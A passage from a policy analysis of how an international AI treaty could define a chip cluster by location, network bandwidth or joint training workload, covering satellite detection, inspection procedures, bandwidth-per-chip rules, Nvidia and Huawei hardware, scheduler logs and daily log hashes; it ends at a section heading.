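The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the practice in *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012). Summit owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied it through underground pipelines. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and other people owned the land in between. The plant alone emitted just under 100 tons of pollutants a year, the threshold for needing a federal operating permit. Adding the emissions from any one well would have put the total over the threshold. The EPA decided that the plant and wells were adjacent because they were "truly interrelated", so Summit needed the permit.

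Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance, and that a connection between two places shows only what they can do together. The agency's lawyers had argued that distance means little without a purpose, since a mile is close for a driver but not for someone throwing a softball. The majority accepted that context matters to some extent, since two states can be adjacent on the scale of a country and two houses on the scale of a street. But it did not accept that the purpose of the activities changes how near they are. The majority set no specific distance and sent the case back for the agency to decide whether the wells were physically close enough.

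The EPA followed the ruling only in the states under that court until another court struck down the unequal treatment. The agency's acting head of air policy made the change nationwide in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), which told regional offices to consider only proximity in every industry except oil and gas. She relied partly on the agency's reasoning from 1980, when it refused to make functional links a separate criterion because they would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". The agency also refused in 1980 to set a fixed distance, and left officials to decide case by case.

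Stretching "adjacent" to cover sites that work together would cause much worse problems for computers than it did for gas wells. Summit's pipelines reached eight miles, but a fibre line can join data centres on different continents. "Adjacent" would no longer have anything to do with distance, and inspectors would have to examine contracts and network diagrams to learn where a site ended. The narrow meaning leaves out separate campuses that work together, but an AI treaty can cover them with a network or workload test joined by "or". The air-permit rule has no such alternative, since a source must meet all its conditions. The place test should therefore depend on physical position alone.

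The American practice of deciding each case separately would also work poorly in a treaty. An owner in Michigan could ask a court what "adjacent" meant and had to accept the answer, but two governments disputing an AI campus may have no court that both accept. That is a strong reason to put a number in the text, even if any number is somewhat arbitrary. The condition about industrial groups would add little, because data centres are all in much the same business.

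### Evidence from outside the fence

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish evidence that a state can gather on its own, such as satellite images, from evidence that requires the other side's cooperation. At least for large sites, the place test can make more use of evidence a state gathers on its own than the network and job tests can.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign. *How to Catch a GPU*, the July 2026 review, describes how that sign fades as a site becomes smaller:

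| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | One 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

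The largest of these installations fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings of that size seldom have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At 100 H100-equivalents, nothing on the outside distinguishes the site, because 43% of all American commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units.

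The review concludes that sites which nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. This figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a single piece of open research, a classifier by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. But the explanation based on cooling equipment doesn't depend on the classifier, and it also suggests that smaller sites are harder to detect.

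Thermal images can help show whether a site's machines are running. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so a running site of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts, and an infrared sensor may detect the warm equipment or exhaust air. However, the place test also counts chips that are switched off, which a thermal image can't detect. A cold hall may be empty, or it may hold a large cluster that its owner switches off when the satellite passes.

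Electricity records have the same weakness, but they cover the whole year. AI data centres tend to draw a high, steady load, whereas the consumption of most commercial buildings rises and falls. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also run steadily, and the review cites a count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. At 100 kilowatts, the site does not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but only if the inspected state opens its airspace, and these pictures would also show only the outside of the building.

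Concealment makes all of this harder. The review does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it suggests that one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Its rough ceiling on hidden chips is based on sales. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the review, much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but it would also be enough for more than 60,000 separate groups of 16 chips.

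The MIRI draft's limit is about 600 times smaller than the size at which satellites become reliable. For sites in between, *If Anyone Builds It* relies on the domestic authorities, who can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. International inspectors would oversee the search. This may work in a country that wants to comply, but if the government itself is hiding a cluster, inspectors cannot rely on its officials to find it.

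### Evidence from inside the building

Once inside a data centre, inspectors need to see very little secret information to apply the place test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the basic procedure. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. They don't need to read any code or see what a model has learned, and the procedure requires no new technology.

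Inspectors can use floor plans to decide where to look. The chemical convention is again a model, since it requires states to supply an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams for their most sensitive facility. For a data centre, the plan would mark each hall, the racks in it, and the lines that bring in power and cooling. Inspectors can then walk through the building and check its measurements against the plan. They should ask for an explanation if a wall is three metres from where the plan shows it, or if a cooling pipe leads to a room with no declared equipment.

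Counting the chips is slow but simple. A hall with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so a team might count every server and open a random sample to check that each contains the declared number. The team must also record the chip model, because the treaty's limit is in H100-equivalents and chips of different generations may look much the same from outside the case.

Inspectors can roughly check a declared chip count against the building's power draw. The review's figures imply about 1 kilowatt per H100, including cooling, while xAI's Colossus works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A building that draws 30 megawatts might therefore hold 20,000 to 30,000 H100s. This check would not reveal a few hundred hidden chips, but a declaration of 5,000 would clearly be wrong. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the same power supply can support much more computing than it could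 a few years earlier.

Serial numbers let inspectors detect swapped chips, which a count alone would miss. Suppose an owner has 20,000 chips at a declared campus and 10,000 at a secret one. Between inspections, the owner could move 5,000 chips from the campus to the secret site and replace them with others, and inspectors would still count 20,000. With a list of serial numbers, they would notice that 5,000 chips had changed and could ask where the missing ones were. Printed labels are easy to copy, so serial numbers are more useful when inspectors can compare them with the manufacturer's records.

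This is partly why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and inspectors who have tracked a chip from the factory do not have to find it again by satellite. They would still use the place test to decide which chips belong together, but they would start with a list of chips and locate each one instead of searching buildings for them.

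### Neighbours and distant partners

Even a perfect count of the chips in one place would include unrelated chips nearby and miss chips at other sites that are part of the same operation. An exception for independent owners would remove most of the unrelated chips from the count. To cover distributed operations, the place test would need a lower size limit, so that each site was large enough to count on its own.

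That remedy is limited by what outsiders can detect. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. But outsiders cannot use satellites, power records or aircraft to pick out small data centres. An owner who divides 100,000 H100s among 100 ordinary buildings has 1,000 in each, far above the MIRI limit but well below the size that outsiders can reliably detect.

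*If Anyone Builds It* suggests moving small groups of chips into larger data centres, where their owners would continue to use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could then count the chips easily. But a definition based only on location would treat all the chips in a data centre as one cluster, even though they would belong to many unrelated owners.

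## Counting chips on one network

Chips can train a model together only if a fast enough connection links them, whether or not they are in the same building. The network test therefore depends only on the links between nodes. To apply it, inspectors need a list of these links and a rule for deciding which nodes form a cluster.

### From a list of cables to a list of clusters

The phrase "transitively connected" in the 2023 executive order implies a rule that anyone can carry out by hand:

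1. List every node with its H100-equivalents. Include the switches, as nodes without chips.
2. List every link between two nodes, with its speed.
3. Delete every link that does not exceed the threshold.
4. Start at any node and mark every other node that the remaining links lead to, directly or through other nodes. Together they form one group. Repeat with the unmarked nodes until none is left.

A group above the treaty's size limit is a cluster. As an example, take six nodes, A to F, with eight H100s each and five cables between them:

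| Cable | Speed |
|---|---|
| A–B | 400 Gbit/s |
| B–C | 200 Gbit/s |
| C–D | 50 Gbit/s |
| D–E | 400 Gbit/s |
| E–F | 10 Gbit/s |

With a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, the cables C–D and E–F don't count. The remaining cables connect A to B and B to C, so these three nodes form a group of 24 chips, although no cable runs from A to C. D and E form a group of 16, and F is a separate group of 8. If the size limit is 16 H100-equivalents, only the first group exceeds it.

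The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 300 Gbit/s, the cable B–C is also excluded, and no group has more than 16 chips. At 25 Gbit/s, the cable C–D is included, and nodes A to E become one cluster of 40 chips. But two governments using the same list and the same threshold will always find the same groups, and a computer can find them among a hundred thousand nodes in seconds.

### Why the speed of a single link misleads

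Suppose two halls hold 10,000 H100s each and are connected by a single 200 Gbit/s cable. The cable exceeds the executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s, so the procedure merges the halls into one cluster of 20,000 chips. But the cable is so slow that the halls could hardly train a model together. In each step of training DeepSeek-R1, each hall would add up the gradients from its own chips and send the total, about 1.34 terabytes, to the other hall. The cable carries 25 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would take about 54 seconds. If the calculation takes ten seconds, a joint step would last 64 seconds. In that time, one hall working alone would process about three times as much data as the two halls working together.

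If a hundred cables of 100 Gbit/s each replace the single cable, none of them exceeds the threshold, so the procedure deletes them all and counts two clusters. But together they carry 1,250 gigabytes per second, and the exchange takes about one second. An owner could avoid a combined count by buying many slower cables.

Adding up all the links between the halls solves both problems. The totals are 200 and 10,000 Gbit/s, and any threshold between them gives the right answer. However, a total doesn't reflect the size of the halls. If each hall had only 200 H100s, computing the same step would take 500 seconds instead of ten, and a 54-second exchange would matter much less.

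| Links between the halls | H100s in each hall | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per chip | Calculation | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cable of 200 Gbit/s | 10,000 | 200 Gbit/s | 0.02 Gbit/s | 10 s | 54 s |
| A hundred cables of 100 Gbit/s | 10,000 | 10,000 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 s | 1.1 s |
| One cable of 200 Gbit/s | 200 | 200 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 500 s | 54 s |

In the second and third rows the exchange adds the same 11% to each step, because the bandwidth per chip is the same. The reason is visible in the formula for the delay:

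exchange time ÷ calculation time = (gradient ÷ bandwidth) ÷ (work per step ÷ (chips × speed per chip))

For a given model, type of chip and amount of work per step, whether two halls gain from working together depends only on the bandwidth per chip. They gain nothing once exchanging data takes as long as the calculation, which in this example happens at about 0.1 Gbit/s per chip.

### What the draft treaty adds up

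Scher and colleagues apply their limit of 25 Gbit/s to the "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", but they don't say which links count toward it. If internet connections count, then 250 nodes in separate offices, each with one H100 and a 0.1 Gbit/s connection, would have a total bandwidth of exactly 25 Gbit/s. Adding one more office would turn all 251 nodes into a cluster, although they could not train a large model together. Even if each node could hold a copy of DeepSeek-R1, each training step would need less than 15 minutes of calculation and about 30 hours to send the gradient.

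Other ways of adding give very different totals. Each transfer occupies the connections of two nodes, so at most 125 pairs of the 250 nodes can exchange data at full speed at once, for a total of 12.5 Gbit/s. Counting 0.1 Gbit/s for each of the 31,125 possible pairs gives about 3,100 Gbit/s. The drafters probably intended none of these totals, because their comparison of the limit with ordinary internet connections only makes sense for the links of a single node.

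A clearer text would combine a total with a figure per chip:

> Two groups of nodes count as one if the links between them can carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total and more than 0.1 Gbit/s for each H100-equivalent in the smaller group.

The treaty also has to fix the order in which inspectors compare groups. Six nodes can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each further node, so inspectors can't test every division of a large network. They can start with each node as its own group, merge the two groups with the highest bandwidth per chip between them, and repeat until no pair passes the test. The nodes inside each hall then merge first. When inspectors compare the two large halls, each is a group of 10,000 chips, and the single cable between them provides too little bandwidth per chip to merge them. The offices also stay separate, however many there are,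 because no two of them have more than 0.1 Gbit/s between them.

This rule misses some small groups. Two offices with 16 H100s each and a 10 Gbit/s line between them fall below the 25 Gbit/s total, although they would lose little time training a model that fits in their memory. Lowering the total would catch them but also many ordinary office networks, so it seems better to leave such cases to the workload test.

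The figure of 0.1 Gbit/s is also open to argument, but it is far below what operators build for training. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 chips in eight "islands". Links between islands are one-seventh as fast as those within them, because full speed everywhere would cost too much. If each chip has 400 Gbit/s inside its island, it has about 57 Gbit/s between islands, which is plenty for training. A threshold of 100 Gbit/s per chip would wrongly split this cluster into eight. Speeds inside the islands also rise over time. The design in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives each chip 800 Gbit/s instead of the usual 400.

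At the other extreme, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates a limit strict enough to slow even low-communication training. Its example is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on "pods" of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each pod must send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. Methods that exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often would need 13.1 megabytes per second. The paper sets the limit about a hundred times lower still, at 1 Mbit/s per pod, which leaves enough for a pod that only answers users in text (about 0.7 Mbit/s). Almost every internet connection exceeds this limit, so it could not define a cluster. It is more useful as a restriction on chips that a party has already declared.

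### Links that are slow, idle or switched off

At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting, which operators could set to fast about every 48 hours to load a model. Pods linked this way are separate clusters if the treaty counts enabled capacity (what the current settings permit), but one cluster if it counts installed capacity (what the equipment could carry without new parts).

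Installed capacity is a safer default measure than configured speed, because an operator can change a port from 100 to 400 Gbit/s with a command. But this measure would treat a network that has been slowed down the same as one running at full speed, even where inspectors can monitor the setting. A treaty could count installed capacity unless a seal or camera shows that a slower setting has stayed in place.

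The treaty should count every network, including those used for storage and management. Data centres often have a "back-end" network for traffic between chips and a "front-end" network for loading data and managing the machines. Counting only the back-end network would exempt some real training clusters. Patel and Nishball report that one large company trained across several islands over its front-end network, and that Google used only its front-end network when a run spanned more than one of its TPU pods. But if the treaty simply added up bandwidth over all nodes, management ports alone could reach 25 Gbit/s. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) describes a research cluster, CELLIA, in which every node has a 1 Gbit/s management port, so 26 such nodes would exceed the limit. The test on pairs of groups keeps these small ports from affecting the result.

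Some operators can rearrange their links without touching a cable, by using software to control an optical circuit switch, which redirects light from one fibre to another. Google Cloud lists optical switches as part of its network fabric, and according to Patel and Nishball, they connect racks of 64 TPUs into systems of up to 8,960 chips. An operator could show inspectors 140 separate racks and join them after the visit. The treaty should therefore count the largest group that any setting of the switch can form, even if the operator says it never uses that setting, because the network test concerns what the hardware can do.

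Spare fibre is a harder case because it carries nothing until somebody attaches a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Operators routinely lay more fibre than they need. Counting all of it as fast links would merge many sites with no working connection, but ignoring it would miss connections that technicians can complete in a day. Patel and Nishball note that adding transceivers between switches in two buildings is far easier than replacing the network cards in every server. A reasonable compromise is to register all spare fibre between groups and count it as a link if both ends have free switch ports and the operator has suitable transceivers on site.

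The same approach works for long-distance links. Patel and Nishball give a range of about 50 metres for the cheapest transceivers and 500 metres to 2 kilometres for a type that can cost 2.5 times as much. "Coherent" transceivers reach beyond 2 kilometres, at more than ten times the price. The treaty should say that a link counts whatever its length and whoever owns the fibre. Otherwise an operator could lease a line from a telephone company and argue that it is not part of the data centre's network.

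### The same words for Nvidia and Huawei

A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover very different hardware. The scale-up domain of a GB200 NVL72 runs on Nvidia's NVLink, while the much larger domain of a CloudMatrix384 runs on Huawei's Unified Bus (UB). The wording of a clause could favour one side without naming either company.

"Node" is the first such word. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server, so the whole system works as "a tightly-coupled, large-scale logical node". If a party could declare all 48 servers as one node, there would be no inter-node bandwidth left to measure. The draft treaty avoids this problem by using "hosts/chassis", because a chassis is a physical box. A treaty should also specify that a node's own chips always count together, so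 that a very large chassis cannot escape the test.

Chip counts can also mislead because chips differ in speed. A CloudMatrix384 has 5.3 times as many chips as an NVL72, but its chips are slower. The efficiency figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* imply that each Ascend chip performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 0.76 H100-equivalents, which gives the whole system about 290. A GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so an NVL72 has about 180 H100-equivalents. By this measure, a CloudMatrix384 has 1.6 times the computing power of an NVL72.

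Even "chip" is ambiguous, because each Ascend 910C package contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon). The nodes in *Ascend to Science* (2026) have four packages with eight dies, while those in CloudMatrix384 have eight packages with sixteen. A declaration of "eight processors" could therefore describe either node. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, because the total is the same whether the manufacturer calls a package one chip or two.

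The treaty should define a link as any path over which one node can send data to another, whatever the protocol. A list of approved network types would also be a mistake, because it would include Ethernet and InfiniBand, the usual technologies for links between servers, but might omit NVLink and UB, which are much faster. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that UB has several times the bandwidth of the system's Ethernet-based network for chip traffic.

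The treaty should specify one-way link capacity. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives all its bandwidths for one direction, but manufacturers often advertise the sum of both, so a link that carries 400 Gbit/s each way could appear in one register as 400 and in another as 800. The treaty should also use either bits or bytes throughout, since confusing them changes a figure by a factor of eight.

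### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can begin with an inventory of switches, which shows how many ports there are and therefore how many nodes they can serve. *StrataCL* (2026) explains that in CloudMatrix384, switches inside each node connect to a second layer of switches that joins the nodes together. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, this second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each, or 5,376 ports. Each of the 48 nodes sends one link to each chip, which fills every port, so an operator would need more switches to add a 49th node to this network. Inspectors would still have to check the separate network that connects one CloudMatrix384 to another.

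Transceiver counts are harder to interpret. In one design for about 100,000 H100s, Patel and Nishball count 98,304 transceivers at the servers' end of the network. A different network module cuts the number to 49,152, because each transceiver then carries two 400 Gbit/s links. If the operator puts the switches in the same racks as the servers, copper cables can replace these transceivers. The chips have the same bandwidth in all three cases, so an inventory must record both transceivers and copper cables, and the speed of each.

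Some machines need no switches. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) describes Galaxy, a 32-chip machine with 400 Gbit/s Ethernet ports on the chips themselves. Its chips have 140 direct links to one another, and the wiring can continue into the next machine. An inspector who listed only the switches would find none and might conclude that the chips had no network.

Tracing cables can reveal such links, but nobody can follow every cable in a large hall. If 1% of the cables differ from the operator's plan, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works much less well at the boundary between two groups, where a few cables can decide the result. Three 400 Gbit/s lines are enough to bring two halls of 10,000 H100s above 0.1 Gbit/s per chip, and the fibres fit into one thin cable. Inspectors should therefore trace every line that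 leaves a hall and sample only inside it.

Software can produce a map much faster. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already collect data on how their chips connect and how much bandwidth they use. Management programs such as Nvidia's UFM can show the layout of a whole network. But in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that such programs are secure enough to rely on if the operator wants to cheat. They add that data centres mix equipment from different suppliers, and that a switch or network card has information only about its direct neighbours. Inspectors can make some use of this last limitation by collecting a list of neighbours from each device separately. Every link should appear on the lists from both ends, and a link that appears on only one needs an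 explanation, but a link between two undeclared devices would not appear at all.

Inspectors can test the links between two groups of chips by asking the operator to send data between them as fast as possible. A high result proves that the links are fast, but a low result proves little, because the slowest part of the path determines the speed. The simulations in *BandPilot* (2025), for example, estimate the bandwidth between nodes as the lower of the bandwidth inside each node and the bandwidth between them. An operator could therefore lower the result by running the test on nodes with slow internal connections, or while other jobs were using the network. Inspectors should choose the nodes themselves and compare the result with the port speeds. They might also attach their own meters to the lines. Baker and colleagues consider this more practical between servers than between the chips of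 a scale-up domain, where speeds are about ten times higher and NVLink is proprietary.

Each kind of evidence exposes something that an operator or government may want to protect, and each can become outdated. The times in this table are rough estimates for trained staff with the parts at hand.

| Evidence | What it may expose | How quickly the network can change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of switches, cables and optics | Suppliers, costs and plans for expansion | Hours or days, to install spare equipment |
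| Cable tracing | Critical lines that a saboteur could cut | Minutes, to plug in a cable |
| Port settings | Security rules and the separation of tenants | Seconds, by command |
| Automatic map of the network | The whole layout, including targets for hackers | Seconds or minutes |
| Speed test | Performance of a confidential design | Seconds, by changing port speeds |
| Seals on unused ports | The amount of spare capacity | Minutes, but the broken seal remains |

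Most of this information can stay in the data centre. Inspectors could run the counting procedure on a computer that also stays there, and report only the size of each group and whether it matches the declaration. They would still see the building and its cables, so a government might insist on covering labels or excluding some rooms.

Seals are valuable because they keep working after the inspectors leave. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. Ansari argues that equipment for AI treaties should likewise make tampering evident, since no device can rule it out completely. Seals suit unused ports much better than working ones. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a new cluster of 100,000 chips would come after about 26 minutes. At that rate, technicians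 would have to repair more than 50 links a day and could not wait for an inspector each time.

The draft treaty's 90-day updates work even less well for cables than for chips, because a technician can join two groups in minutes. Advance notice should therefore also cover new capacity between registered groups, and inspectors should return after the change to repeat the procedure for the affected links. Repairs that leave the layout unchanged would only need to be logged. Between visits, cameras could watch the places where cables leave each hall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends checks on the supply of cables, in case someone has modified a "slow" one to run faster. For its very strict limit of 1 Mbit/s, it suggests a metal enclosure around each pod, because a hidden radio transmitter could otherwise carry enough data for training.

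Future chips might help to enforce the boundary. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a design in which each chip checks another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more than a permitted number of chips. Moving a cable would then no longer be enough to enlarge a cluster. But the system would need a secure way to admit replacements for broken chips, and an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices. If each group of chips averages its own gradients first, those devices could pass the results between groups.

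## Counting chips that run one job

Under the workload test, chips count as one cluster if they actually train a model together, not merely if their network is fast enough to let them. The MIRI draft uses the phrase "networked to perform workloads together" but defines neither "workload" nor "together". The phrase could mean that the chips are under one scheduler, that a scheduler has assigned them to one job, or that their results update the same model. The same machines can form one cluster or thousands, depending on which meaning a government chooses.

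### Chips under one scheduler

Counting all the chips under one scheduler as a cluster would be the easiest reading to apply, because an operator knows exactly which machines its scheduler controls. But large companies now use one scheduler for chips all over the world. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's scheduling service of that name, which was designed for hundreds of thousands of chips. The service treats the whole fleet as a "single logical, shared cluster" and uses spare capacity in any region for both training and inference. Under this reading, the fleet would be one cluster even when its users had nothing to do with one another.

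Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *MAST* that Meta's scheduler assigns tens of thousands of training workloads a day to roughly 100,000 GPUs in tens of regions. Half of the workloads that use GPUs need 16 or fewer, and 99% need 128 or fewer. The largest, which trains language models, needs tens of thousands. At least half of these workloads would therefore not exceed the MIRI limit even if every GPU were an H100, but a definition based on a shared scheduler would place them all in a cluster of roughly 100,000 chips.

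It is also unclear which program counts as the scheduler. MAST has a global program that manages the queue, regional programs that choose the machines, and cluster managers that start the work. The largest regional program handles about 20,000 GPUs, divided into some 20 "dynamic clusters" of about 1,000 each. These clusters are only lists in software, which Meta recalculates about every 30 minutes. An operator could declare 100,000, 20,000 or 1,000 chips, depending on which level it chose. It could also install a second scheduler and declare two clusters.

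China's national computing network raises the same problem for a whole country. In May 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu, China's industry ministry published the *算力互联互通行动计划* (action plan for interconnecting computing power). The plan calls for scheduling across owners, chip types and regions by 2026, and for standard connections between public computing resources nationwide by 2028. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that about 70% of the country's AI computing resources are on a national "monitoring and distribution platform". Huanqiu gives the total capacity in March 2026 as 1.88 × 10^21 operations per second. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, the 70% on the platform equals about 1.3 million H100s.

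Connection to the platform does not prove that it can assign work to all those chips. The ministry's September 2026 announcement, covered in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), concerned nationwide monitoring, which takes less control than scheduling. At the city level, the Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a call for partners, requires participating suppliers to place their chips under the city platform's scheduling. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for a computing hub, sets a 2027 target of 10^20 operations per second of schedulable AI computing and more than 10,000 firms that use computing power. That capacity equals the size limit in the American executive order, but if it were split equally among 10,000 firms, each would have the equivalent of about ten H100s.

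Work on these networks includes factory inspection and county medical services, according to Science and Technology Daily, and Huanqiu's examples include a weather forecasting firm in Beijing and an antibody laboratory in Zhengzhou. But a treaty could not simply exempt the programme, because the action plan also aims at joint training on mixed clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, for models with trillions of parameters. The network scientist Liu Yunjie reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site, according to *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* in the newsletter Ginger River Review. This is his own account, which outsiders would need to check.

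A common scheduler is still worth declaring, because it can quickly turn unrelated chips into a joint operation. MAST typically takes two and a half minutes to set up a workload's software on its machines, and ten minutes or more for a very large language model. The range of possible joint operations is also growing. In 2024, Choudhury and colleagues wrote that splitting a training workload between regions would make its performance unacceptable. Li, Golden and colleagues report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026) that Meta has run single training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since its Llama 4 models, and wants to extend them across regions.

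### Chips assigned to one job

Counting by job would separate Meta's thousands of small workloads, but the operator decides what a job is. In Meta's scheduler, MAST, a single model's training workload can consist of four jobs that separately train the model, prepare the data, store and distribute the parameters, and evaluate the result.

Meta divides the work this way for technical reasons, but an owner could do it to stay below a limit. The owner of 160 H100s could submit ten jobs of 16 chips each and have them exchange updates through shared files. The scheduler would list ten jobs, none above the MIRI limit. Scheduler records can also make small experiments look like one large job, since a researcher may submit a hundred of them under one job name to save typing.

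A job need not run on a fixed number of chips. In Singularity, the user's program specifies a number of workers, or parts of the program that run in parallel. The scheduler decides how many chips these workers occupy and can change the number while the job runs. A job with 64 workers might use 64 chips at first and 16 later, when four workers take turns on each chip. Shukla and colleagues report that the speed overhead of this sharing is only 2 to 3% and that the user need not know about it. A declaration based on the user's request could therefore be wrong by a factor of four without any intention to deceive. The treaty would have to count chips instead of workers, and use the largest number that the job occupies at any one time.

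To enforce a ban on misleading job labels, an inspector would have to know whether ten separately labeled jobs train one model, so the treaty's definition may as well refer to the model directly.

### Chips whose results update the same model

A simple version would count chips together if the same training run uses their results to update one model's parameters. This covers the 160 H100s in ten jobs and leaves out the weather forecaster and the antibody laboratory. But several kinds of work contribute to a model without calculating its gradients.

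Whether to count chips that generate training data matters most. In reinforcement learning, a run might use 9,000 chips to produce answers and 1,000 to learn from them, and a definition limited to chips that compute gradients would leave out the 9,000. But counting every chip that ever produced training data would put a developer's chips in the same cluster as those of any company whose model wrote part of an old dataset. A workable rule is to include chips that generate data for a run while it is in progress, and to count data completed earlier only towards the run's total computation. An owner could try to avoid this rule by generating all the data in advance, but reinforcement learning usually needs answers from a recent version of the model, which does not exist until the run is under way.

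Chips that evaluate a model should count as part of the cluster only if the scores feed back into training automatically, for example as a reward or to decide which copy of the model continues. If people only read the scores, the evaluation does not directly change the model's parameters, and a testing company's chips should not count as part of its client's cluster. This distinction is imperfect, because an engineer who reads the scores may change the next day's settings. But counting these chips or not makes little difference to the total as long as evaluation uses few chips compared with training.

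Failed runs have to count. An inspector who arrives in the third week cannot know whether a run will succeed, and an operator could call any inconvenient run a failure. A definition that required a finished model would also exempt every run that its owner had not yet completed. With these decisions, the clause could read:

> Chips belong to one cluster if the same training run uses their results to update the parameters of one model. This includes chips that generate data for the run while it is in progress, and chips that evaluate the model if their scores are automatically fed back into the training. The clause applies wherever the chips are, however the operator divides the work into jobs, and whether or not the run produces a finished model.

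The clause still leaves a gap when an owner trains ten copies of a model, each on a separate group of chips, and averages their parameters only at the end. It covers the groups once the owner merges the copies, but before then an inspector would find ten seemingly unrelated runs. A treaty would need a separate duty to declare such mergers in advance.

### Scheduler logs

Inspectors looking for joint use would naturally start with the scheduler's log, which lists who submitted each job, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. MAST makes about 100,000 scheduling attempts a day, so a log covering the 90 days between two updates of the treaty's register would have about nine million entries. Inspectors would need software to search it for jobs that started together, ran for the same length of time and wrote to the same files.

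Shared input data does not reliably show that chips are running one job, because teams that don't know of each other may train on the same data. At Meta, a typical section of the data warehouse is used by three different training workloads, and the most popular 1% of sections are each used by at least 45.

A log's main weakness is that the inspected party writes it. An operator can delete entries, give related jobs unrelated names, or start work without using the scheduler. Comparing records from different levels helps a little, because a false entry in a system like MAST would have to agree with the global queue, the regional allocation and the cluster manager's record of what it started. Singularity passes every instruction from a job to a chip through an intermediate program, which could keep a record closer to the hardware. But the same company controls all this software, so a government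 that wanted to cheat could order it to change every record.

Inspectors can compare the log with measurements that the operator doesn't control, such as a sealed electricity meter. If a hall draws full power while the log lists its chips as idle, the log is wrong. If the hall draws little power while the log lists its chips as allocated, the log may still be right, because an allocated chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. Choudhury and colleagues distinguish between allocated and busy chips for this reason.

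The treaty could also make it harder to rewrite the log after an inspector becomes suspicious. Each day, the operator would send inspectors a hash of that day's log, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash. Inspectors would learn nothing about the jobs from the hash, but if they later asked for the log of 3 May, the operator would have to produce the version it hashed that day. The operator could still falsify the log, but only before knowing which day inspectors would choose.

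### Saved model states and re-running

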